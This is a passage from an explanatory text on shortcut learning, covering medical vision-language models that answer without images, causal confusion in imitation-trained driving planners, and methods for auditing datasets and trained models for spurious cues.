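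The models seldom mentioned that an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 further questions about images that they never supplied, and the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the usual format and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. When told that one image was attached, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed conditions that need urgent care, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed in a clinic, a doctor might receive a plausible report on an image that the model never received. The models acknowledged the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than in their developer interfaces, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

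The most extreme result came from a small language model with 3 billion parameters that could not process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from the public part of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models (the most capable general models of the time) and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training and test questions came from the same process, so wording patterns the model learned in training also helped it on the test. The radiologists had no comparable practice with those patterns. The result exposes a flaw in the benchmark and is no evidence that the model would be useful in treating patients.

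To screen out questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this instruction with simply leaving out the image on three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 scored lower with the instruction on all three. This screening may therefore miss many of these questions. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there, but they did not examine its internal workings.

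In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians had already judged impossible to answer from the text. The questions came from a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and many asked little more than what the diagnosis was. Each had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered |
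|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

Without the image, a smaller model, o4-mini, scored 33.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want.

The last column shows that the order of the options accounted for some of the models' success, but the wrong options mattered more. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. Apparently the model had either relied on which diagnoses appeared together or been trained on the questions, many of which are publicly available. With the image, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.9%, because the wrong options were easy to rule out.

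### Whether a model uses the image it has

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. Removing the image shows that a benchmark permits a shortcut, but not whether the model relies on that shortcut when the image is present. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that models never use images.

Some of their own results show that the images matter. They discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which removed about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks. Luck alone would remove many questions, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of them. On a general benchmark of university-level problems, the models then used the images to correctly answer 67–73% of the remaining questions, all of which they had missed without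 them. On the microscopy benchmark, they got only 15–23% right, about what guessing would give. Either the images did not help them there, or the remaining questions were too hard.

The size of the drop in accuracy after removing an image can also mislead. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-5-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4 for Gemini 2.0. They interpret GPT-4o's drop as the strongest sign of reliance on the images, but also report that it was largely due to the model refusing to answer. A model that used images no better than the others could show the same drop if it refused more often when images were missing.

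Replacing the image with a different real one is more informative. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret the drop as evidence that the models had learned brittle associations between images and answers.

The same figures show that the models were using the images. A model that ignored them would choose each option as often after the swap as before. Its share of original answers before the swap and its share of new answers afterward could add up to at most 100%, but GPT-5's add up to 135%. At least 35% of its answers must therefore have depended on the image. In the other cases, the model may have followed the text, or the new images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues concede.

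*Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) also tests models with the image present. The model must choose between a correct caption and one in which a random medical term replaces the correct term. None of the four specialised medical models tested could do this reliably. Even a high score would not have proved that a model could read the image, because many of the altered captions make no medical sense and a model might reject them without using the image.

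All the general models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores should not be applied to the models that have replaced them. The swap test can be repeated on any new model, and it resembles a situation doctors face in practice. A patient's history may point to pneumonia while the X-ray shows something else, and a model that relies on the written history would then be wrong when the X-ray was most needed.

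## Shortcuts in driving systems trained by imitation

Unlike a model that reads X-rays, a model that steers a car affects its next input, because each action changes what the cameras record a moment later. A model that copies the car's own recent motion can therefore do well in ordinary tests and become dangerous once it controls the car.

Developers often train driving models by imitation learning. They record sensor data and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals at each moment, then train a model to output the driver's action from the sensor data. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the driver's action as the label, so it is a form of ERM. Researchers call the resulting model a policy because it chooses actions. Many recent models output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of wheel and pedal commands, with the path the driver took as the label.

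### What the car was just doing

People drive smoothly, so a car's recent motion predicts its next action well. In a hypothetical minute of city driving, recorded at ten frames a second, the driver switches 12 times between accelerating, coasting and braking. A model that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame, with no information about the road, is right in 588 of the 600 frames (98%) but wrong in the 12 where the driver reacted to something.

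Learning to recognise red lights and pedestrians could therefore add at most two percentage points. It is also much harder than copying a few numbers, so simplicity bias favours the copying rule. Withholding the speed and the previous action doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can work them out from successive images.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, describes two well-known forms of this failure. In the inertia problem, a policy given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy given past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

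Unlike the hospital tag, the car's motion is also information a good driver needs. A car travelling at 30 metres per second must start braking much earlier than one travelling at 10, so a developer who deletes the speed input removes useful information along with the shortcut.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a standard illustration with two hypothetical models of the same design. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

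This is causal confusion, in which the model treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver starts to brake, which turns on the light, and then keeps braking because the pedestrian is still there. P(brake | light on) is therefore close to 1 in the recordings. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake more often, so P(brake | do(light on)) equals the ordinary rate of braking.

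De Haan and colleagues took computer-generated demonstrations of video games and printed the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, a model trained on these images predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations better than a model trained on the original images, but it scored worse when it played the game. They also reproduce earlier results from a realistic driving simulation. A model with access to the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the models drove, the one with the past path averaged 6.49 collisions and the other averaged 3.38, although both figures varied widely.

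"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" uses real interventions to find which inputs cause the driver's action. If the input has n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The method trains one network that can act on any of these sets, then finds the right set either by asking an expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree, or by letting the policies act and comparing the results. The paper acknowledges that asking an expert may be impossible for driving, since it could require putting a person in danger.

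### Why the shortcut passes one test and fails the other

In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded frame and predicts what the driver did next. The next frame comes from the same recording, whatever the model predicted. In a closed-loop test, the model's action moves the car, usually a simulated one, and the next frame shows the result.

Suppose the driver in a recording brakes for four seconds, starting at frame 100, because the car ahead has slowed. In an open-loop test, the copying rule gets frame 100 wrong. From frame 101 on, its input shows that the driver was already braking, so it correctly outputs "brake" and makes only one error in 40 frames. In a closed-loop test, it also fails to brake at frame 100, but at frame 101 the previous action in its input is its own, which was to keep going. It repeats that action until it hits the car ahead. For the same reason, a car that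 has stopped at a red light may never start again.

The car's earlier motion is a useful cue in the recording because the person who produced it was watching the road. In use, the model produces that motion itself, so the distribution shifts as soon as the model takes control, even on the same streets in the same car, whereas the tag rule stayed accurate at the two original hospitals.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this failure causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that some instead attribute it to feedback, in which a model's own errors lead it into unfamiliar situations. The two accounts are compatible here, since feedback breaks the link between past motion and the right action.

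Open-loop tests remain common because they are easy to run and use real driving data. A closed-loop simulator has to model how other road users would react and what the cameras would record. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes both as unsolved problems that create a gap between simulation and reality.

### A planner without cameras

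Many researchers have compared driving models on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. Each model plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Its error is the average distance in metres between that path and the one the driver took, and its collision rate is how often the planned path overlaps another object.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no images. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD had a lower collision rate (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test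 samples.

Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set the command to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds, so the command revealed part of the answer. They also found that the usual collision check, which divides the road into half-metre squares, wrongly counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a finer grid. They removed the car's past positions from the small network's input because a human driver had produced them, and they also measured how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road.

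| Planner | Cameras | Own motion | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

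Without information about the car's own motion, both camera-based planners had a larger average error than the rule of always driving straight. The rule can beat them because the car goes straight in 73.9% of the data. However, UniAD crossed the road edge least often, with or without the motion inputs.

Li and colleagues edited VAD's inputs to find out what it relied on, since the scores alone don't show this. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect objects, but its planned paths hardly got worse. Changing the speed input altered the paths considerably. The blank-image result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the speed result, because any planner should respond to speed. A car really moving at 100 metres per second, the most extreme value they tried, would cover 300 metres in the three seconds.

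Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and expect planners that perceive the road to be much safer. Their result shows that this benchmark could not measure that advantage. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing as efficient and attributes its problems to the choice of test data and measures. Testing on more turns and adding a road-edge measure do help, but the model's input would still include motion produced by a human who was watching the road.

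### Training the model on its own mistakes

Extra information about the car's motion can make a planner perform worse in closed loop. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Diffusion Planner, an imitation-trained model from 2025, lost nearly 10 percentage points of closed-loop performance when it received additional motion inputs. The paper cites this as a sign of causal confusion.

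Their own remedy is to train in closed loop. The model drives a simulated car among recorded traffic, and at each step it receives a reward for staying close to where the human driver was at that moment. The position part of the reward is

exp(−α · δ / κ),

where δ is the distance between the two cars, κ is how far the human driver's car moved in that step, and α sets how strict the reward is. A second part compares their speeds. A model that copies its previous action and fails to brake drifts away from the human's position and loses reward, so the shortcut now has a cost during training.

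Canevaro and colleagues tested the result on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of human driving. When the other cars reacted to the model, DriveMLP scored 86.5, while the same network trained by behaviour cloning scored 32.4. The best competing imitation planner is a fairer comparison, and it scored 83.3. When the other cars only replayed their recorded paths, that planner and DriveMLP scored almost the same. The motion inputs helped DriveMLP but hurt planners trained in open loop, which suggests that the problem is how those planners learn to use the inputs.

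DriveMLP receives a ready-made description of lanes and nearby objects instead of camera images. Canevaro and colleagues say that such planners do not yet transfer fully from simulation to real roads.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) also combine imitation with learning from rewards, and they introduce a test for the copycat problem. Starting from one second of recorded driving, a program generates several destinations that require going straight, turning or changing lanes. The correct action depends on the destination, so a planner that only continues the recorded motion cannot reach them all. Zhou, Shi and Li report that the combined method drove more safely and adapted better than imitation alone.

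### Results on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in a driving simulator called CARLA. Its driving score reflects how much of a route the model completes and penalises problems such as collisions, and its success rate is the share of tasks the model completes successfully. Three recent remedies change different parts of the system:

| System | Main change | Driving score | Success rate |
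|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | none | 44.35 | 16.91% |
| AdaptiveAD | separates the scene from the car's own motion | 49.47 | 19.23% |
| CausalVAD | adjusts internal signals for driving context | 49.83 | 19.42% |
| Perception-guided training | replaces much of the human path as the training target | 78.08 | 48.64% |

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced AdaptiveAD in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*. One branch of the network plans from the scene without the car's motion, another uses the motion, and a final module combines them. To test whether this design reduced the shortcut, they set the speed input to zero. AdaptiveAD's driving score fell by 29.6 points and VAD's by 29.7. AdaptiveAD still drove better than VAD, but the nearly equal drops give little sign that it depended less on the speed input.

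The much higher scores in the last row come from *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025). They argue that human drivers' paths contain small deviations that nothing in the scene explains, which make it harder to learn what causes a driving decision. Their method moves points on these paths to the centre of the lane where possible, and penalises plans that would overlap the predicted positions of other road users. Causal confusion may not explain the whole gap between the rows, because the systems differ in other ways. DriveMoE, a system designed for closed-loop performance, scored 74.22.

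In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human drivers looked and trained a model to focus on the same parts of the image. On ten Bench2Drive tasks chosen for their risk of causal confusion, the method outperformed behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. They say the method does not address the copycat problem, which arises over time rather than from where the model looks.

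Even the best system in the table fails more than half of its tasks. These are research models tested in simulation, and their failure rates do not apply to commercial driverless cars. A later section covers those cars' safety record.

### What "causal intervention" means in these papers

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, describe their method as causal intervention, but nobody sets a variable on the road. The method is based on a statistical calculation called backdoor adjustment:

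P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

Here S is something in the scene, such as the car ahead braking; Y is the driver's response, such as slowing down; and Z is a common cause of both, such as being at a junction. Suppose that when the car ahead brakes, the driver slows 95% of the time at junctions and 70% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of this braking occurs at junctions, the driver slows in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of the recorded cases. If 20% of all driving takes place at junctions, the figure adjusted for Z is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

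The adjusted figure equals the result of a real intervention only if Z accounts for all the common causes. CausalVAD has no record of these causes, so it runs an already trained VAD model over the training data, groups that model's internal signals into 19 clusters, and uses the clusters as a stand-in for Z. Modules added to the new network then estimate the clusters' influence and adjust the network's signals accordingly. Nothing guarantees that the clusters match the real common causes, particularly as they come from a model that may already use shortcuts.

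The improvement may still be useful, but it has to be judged by its results. With the speed input set to zero, CausalVAD's average error on nuScenes rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres, and the error of its baseline, the smaller VAD model, rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, both increases of about ninefold. With the speed set to 100 metres per second, CausalVAD's error grew about elevenfold and the baseline's about twenty-five-fold, so CausalVAD resisted the more extreme change better.

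### Whether stated reasons guide the driving

Some developers now train vision-language models, which take in images or video and reply in words, to give reasons before choosing an action. The reasons can be wrong even when the action is safe. In one example from the CausalVAD paper, a model called Senna responded safely to a car cutting in, but its stated reason was a low overpass, which had enough clearance.

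Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether counterfactual reasoning makes models respond to the causes of accidents. They trained two versions of each of five open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on accident videos. Both versions described the scene and chose whether to stop, slow down or keep going, but one first had to reason about a counterfactual, such as whether the accident would have happened without its cause.

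The counterfactual versions were more cautious. Across the five models, their accuracy was 6 to 24 percentage points higher when stopping was correct and 0.5 to 16 points lower when continuing was correct. On ordinary videos without accidents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down in 61–69% of cases with counterfactual training and 12–25% without it, depending on the rest of its training. Further training with rewards did not remove this bias toward caution.

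Oh and Lee then removed different things from the frames before a collision and counted how often the decision changed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before the reward training:

| Removed from the video | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Patch of background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

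People changed their decisions far more often when the cause disappeared than when something irrelevant did. Removing the cause changed the models' decisions at most five percentage points more often than removing an irrelevant object. The models' decisions were also unstable, since removing a patch of background changed about half of them in this example. That instability could hide a weak response to the cause, but a driver needs to respond strongly to it.

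The cautious bias may also explain some earlier gains on open-loop benchmarks, because most recorded paths are straight and a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error. In a separate test on ordinary driving, Oh and Lee examined 1,676 cases in which the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways. A model trained with counterfactuals planned such a movement in 5.6% of these cases, compared with 18.9% for a model trained without counterfactuals.

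Oh and Lee conclude that the reasoning works as a linguistic shortcut, but they have not established what triggers it. When they added text to ordinary driving videos, the counterfactual versions braked more often after neutral text than after warnings of danger, so alarming words alone do not explain the bias. They caution that larger closed models and models built for driving may behave differently. The removal test requires only a model's decisions, so it could be repeated on those systems without access to their internals.

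## Auditing a dataset before training

The tests described so far need a trained model, but a shortcut depends on a link between a cue and the label that is already in the data. A developer can therefore look for likely shortcuts before training.

### Listing cues from a causal graph

An audit starts with how the data were produced. For the tagged scans, a developer would follow each scan from the illness through referral, scanning and storage to the finished dataset, and draw an arrow wherever one step affects another. She would then list every factor that affects the image and look for paths between each factor and the label.

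Only open paths matter, because only they make the variables at their two ends associated in the data. Bellamy and colleagues give the standard rule for deciding which paths are open. Holding a step along a path fixed closes the path, so pneumonia → hospital → tag is open in the pooled scans but closed within one hospital. A common effect instead blocks the path until that effect is held fixed. Pneumonia → inclusion ← tag is therefore open, because every scan in the dataset has been included.

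In Bellamy and colleagues' COVID-19 example, the number of ribs has no open path to the disease, and a network with enough data will learn to ignore it. Lung opacity and the hospital's watermark both have open paths, and a network will use both, so the developer has to judge which path will still hold in deployment. Bellamy and colleagues recommend removing the shortcuts before training, but they give no numerical definition of a path that will still hold.

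The graph is useful partly because one step can leave several traces in the data. In the tag example, the path from pneumonia to hospital continues to the tag, the scanner's signature, and the way the archive stores its files.

The way a dataset was collected also suggests which cues to expect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines scanned documents that lawyers gathered for litigation and researchers later used to train classifiers. The pages carry identification codes because legal discovery requires them. An auditor can likewise anticipate the typical defects of web scrapes and administrative records.

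### Utility and detectability

A graph lists possible shortcuts but doesn't measure how strong each one is. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a way to rank them. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extends it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. By July 2026, G-AUDIT had appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

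The method takes each attribute A that someone recorded about the examples, such as the scanner or the patient's age, and gives it two scores. Utility is the amount that A reveals about the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits (1 bit for a fair coin), and MI is mutual information. This score can be computed from the records alone, without images or training.

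Detectability is how well a network can read the attribute from the input. The auditor splits the data into several parts, often three, trains a network to predict A on all but one of them, and collects its predictions  for the remaining part. After each part has had its turn, every example has a prediction from a network that never trained on it. In *Data AUDIT*, detectability is the information these predictions share with the true attribute among examples with the same label:

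CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y),

where Â is the predicted attribute.

The 2,000 tagged scans show why the label has to be held fixed. Half of the patients have pneumonia, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. Once we know whether a scan has the tag, the odds are nine to one for or against pneumonia and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the tag's utility is 0.53. We can add two more attributes to the example. One is a payment code that matches the disease as often as the tag does but leaves no trace in the image. The other is a letter L or R at the edge of the image, which is unrelated to the disease.

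| Attribute | Utility | Network predicts it correctly | Detectability, ignoring the label | Detectability, label held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner tag | 0.53 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Payment code | 0.53 | 90% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Letter L or R | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network can predict the payment code 90% of the time by recognising pneumonia in the lungs and guessing the code that usually goes with it, which makes the code appear visible in the images. But the network makes the same guess for every pneumonia patient, so its guess can't distinguish those who have the other code. Pavlak and colleagues tested this with real photographs of skin lesions by inventing an attribute that correlated with malignancy and leaving the images unchanged. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance, but the score with the label held fixed was indistinguishable from zero.

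The tag scores lower than the letter in the last column, even though the network detects both perfectly, because the diagnosis alone largely predicts who has a tag. Both papers rescale their scores to make attributes comparable, but Pavlak and colleagues still found that detectability fell as utility rose. If every sick patient has a tag and no healthy one does, the label fully determines who has a tag, so the tag's detectability is zero however large it is printed. Many early COVID-19 datasets were like this. An auditor should treat a utility close to the maximum as a warning on its own.

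G-AUDIT holds the label fixed in a slightly different way. It trains a separate network for each value of the label, then pools the predictions and computes MI(A;Â). Followed literally, this procedure could make the payment code look detectable again. If the inputs contain no trace of the code, each network might predict whichever code is more common among its own patients, and the pooled predictions would again follow the diagnosis. Computing the mutual information within each label, as in *Data AUDIT*, avoids the problem.

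### When the input causes the label

Holding the label fixed is right when the disease shapes the image, but it can mislead when the label comes from the input, because Berkson's paradox applies here too. Suppose a radiologist writes "pneumonia" whenever the scan shows a shadow or the referral letter mentions a fever, and shadows and fevers are unrelated. Among the scans labelled "pneumonia", every scan whose letter doesn't mention a fever must show a shadow. A network could then use the shadow to predict what the letter said, although the image contains no trace of the letter.

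Drenkow and colleagues therefore drop the conditioning when the input causes the label. The auditor has to know which case applies, because this cannot be determined from the scores. If the causal direction is unclear, G-AUDIT can compute both versions.

### Checking the scores against trained models

Pavlak and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how trained models behave. They used 7,387 skin-lesion photographs from HAM10000, a public collection from two sites, and added artefacts such as image compression to malignant lesions more often than to benign ones. They trained models to recognise malignancy, then tested them with the artefact distributed as in training and again in the worst case, with the artefact on every benign lesion and no malignant one.

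An artefact counted as detectable if its score exceeded 95% of the scores for shuffled versions of the attribute. Of 36 combinations of artefact and utility, 32 passed. The other four involved very light compression, which made almost no difference to the models' AUC. Higher utility went with a larger loss in the worst case. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally did more damage, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.72 and 0.80.

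This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, but the method's developers produced it using one dataset and artefacts they had added.

### What the audits flagged

In HAM10000's records, the attribute of greatest concern was the image's source, followed by skin tone, the presence of a ruler, and ink markings. This ranking applies only to HAM10000. Ink markings ranked last of these four, but The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that produced 40% more false positives on images with clinicians' markings.

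The G-AUDIT paper repeats the exercise on ISIC 2019, a larger collection with 25,331 training images, again with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin tone | 0.000 | 0.424 |

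Nobody would expect the height of a file to say anything about cancer. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it stands in for the camera or the clinic. They had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, and the networks could still tell what the original height had been. An audit limited to age, sex and skin tone, the attributes people usually check for bias, would have missed all three of the top entries. (A utility of zero for skin tone doesn't show that a model will work equally well on all skin tones. It may still do worse on those with few examples.)

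Drenkow and colleagues also estimate how much harm a cue with a low utility, around 0.05, could do. They insert an artificial marker that a network can always detect, vary how closely it follows the label, and train a model at each setting. Then they reverse the marker in the test set and measure how much performance drops. At the utilities observed in ISIC 2019, AUC fell by about 0.2. In a balanced dataset, a two-valued cue with a utility of 0.05 matches the label in about 63% of cases. That is close to the five-to-three split at which the photoacoustic scanners in an earlier section already produced some bias.

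The same paper audits 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient. Clinical specialty was more informative than race or sex in two of the three tasks. But specialty overlaps with both. About 95% of paediatric patients were Black and all obstetric patients were female, so a model that relies on specialty can still treat groups unequally.

The last audit covers 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Others were treatments, including ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure, which could serve as shortcuts like chest tubes in X-rays.

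### Encrypted network traffic

A similar audit from computer security shows that the idea is not specific to medicine. Network operators train classifiers to identify which application, or which family of malware, produced a stream of encrypted traffic. The contents are unreadable, which leaves the models with addresses, counters, timing and the encrypted bytes themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, examined 19 public datasets and ranked the fields in each by adjusted mutual information:

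AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I]).

I is the mutual information between a field X and the label Y, and E[I] is its average over random shuffles of the labels. Correcting for E[I] matters for fields with many values, because a serial number unique to each example identifies every label in the dataset but is useless on new data. These fields have no detectability score because they are part of the input.

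Internet addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three kinds of task, and Wang and colleagues class them as identifiers that leak the label. A separate category contains counters and timestamps whose starting values mark a particular session. Replacing these values with the change from one packet to the next keeps the useful information. Some other fields mainly reflect the state of the network. One is the window size, which is the amount of data a device is ready to receive. Its distribution differed greatly between a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one (a divergence of 2.36, compared with 0.06 for packet length).

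On six of the datasets, Wang and colleagues also compared a large pretrained network, NetMamba, with a simple decision tree. Blanking out the addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy on every dataset, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. Blanking out the server name, which they place in the same category, changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

### How far to trust a score

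An audit can assess only what someone has recorded. DeGrave and colleagues found that the position of the patient's shoulders helped reveal the source of a COVID-19 X-ray, but hospitals don't record shoulder position. Records can also be too coarse. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, had to combine Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into one group because the samples were small. According to its documentation, this may hide patterns specific to one of those groups.

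Scoring attributes one at a time can also miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of attributes. Suppose the tag is black or white and sits in the left or right corner. If white tags on the left and black tags on the right indicate pneumonia, and the other two combinations indicate health, then colour and position each have a utility of zero, but together they determine the label. G-AUDIT assumes that such exact cancellations do not occur.

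A high score doesn't prove a fault either. Age predicts skin cancer because older people get it more often, and Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and place on the body out of their ranking for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that the server name may be a fair clue to which app is running but a poor clue to malware, because malware makers can change it. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether a predictive feature is legitimate and record that knowledge in the causal graph.

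A model may not use a cue, even one that everyone agrees is spurious. In one dataset of virtual private network traffic, blanking out the sequence and acknowledgement numbers cut NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, while the decision tree lost only 1.4 points. Both models used the same data, so the audit score could not have predicted both results. Wang and colleagues had concluded from the scores that these numbers were not strong shortcuts in this kind of traffic.

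Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for a cue that is present in the training data but ignored by the model. The data were multiple-choice questions for language models, with right answers taken from real documents and wrong ones written by a model. A classifier given only surface statistics, such as word rarity, could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance (AUC 0.562). Xin trained one model on these questions and another on a version with every option reworded or restyled, then tested both with an original wrong answer put back among the reworded options. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, so training on the original data had not made the model more reliant on the cue. This is weak evidence because the cue was faint, each model had only one short training run, and both scored below the 25%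 expected from guessing.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a procedure for auditing tests of the filters that block harmful actions by AI agents. If a cue such as the length of the agent's record predicts the label, the auditor checks whether the filter's decisions also correlate with the cue, and then whether changing only the cue changes those decisions.

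## Finding shortcuts in a trained model

An audit of the data produces a list of possible shortcuts, and the developer then has to find out which ones the trained model uses. The most direct tests require a specific cue and a record of which examples contain it. Others require only a suspected attribute, such as the patient's age, and a few need neither a cue nor an attribute.

### Scoring groups and editing the cue

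If the developer knows which scans have the tag, she can score the four groups separately. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained a network to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of celebrities. All but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man whose hair was not blond. On a test set with groups of equal size, the network classified 68.5% of the photographs correctly overall, but 20.8% in its worst group.

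A gap like this may indicate a shortcut, but it has other possible causes. One group may be harder to diagnose or have less reliable labels. The worst-performing group is also often small, which makes its measured accuracy imprecise. With 25 scans and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 8 percentage points.

Editing the cue avoids these problems because it compares each scan with an altered copy of itself. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use such edits to calculate a spurious score. They take images without the cue that the model doesn't assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and calculate the fraction that switch to that class. If a model classifies 400 untagged scans as healthy, and adding the tag changes 360 of those predictions to pneumonia, its spurious score is 0.9. They treated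 a score above 0.85 as reliance on the cue and a score below 0.1 as independence from it.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, edited images by removing or adding a source tag. The tag appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard photograph collection. Removing it weakened the "horse" output of an older type of classifier but hardly affected a neural network's. Adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

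An edit shows that a model relies on a feature only if it changes nothing else. Covering the tag with a black square also adds the square, and the model may respond to that. Placing the same square elsewhere on the scan is a useful control. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an intervention supports a claim about its effect under the conditions tested, while observation alone supports only a claim of association. The 360 changed answers therefore show how that tag affects the model's answers on those scans, but not what a different tag would do at another hospital.

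### Attributes that nobody can erase

Age affects an entire chest X-ray, so a developer can't simply remove it to see whether the diagnosis changes. A common substitute is to check whether a simple predictor can recover age from the model's internal signals. But the model may carry information about age that has no effect on its diagnosis.

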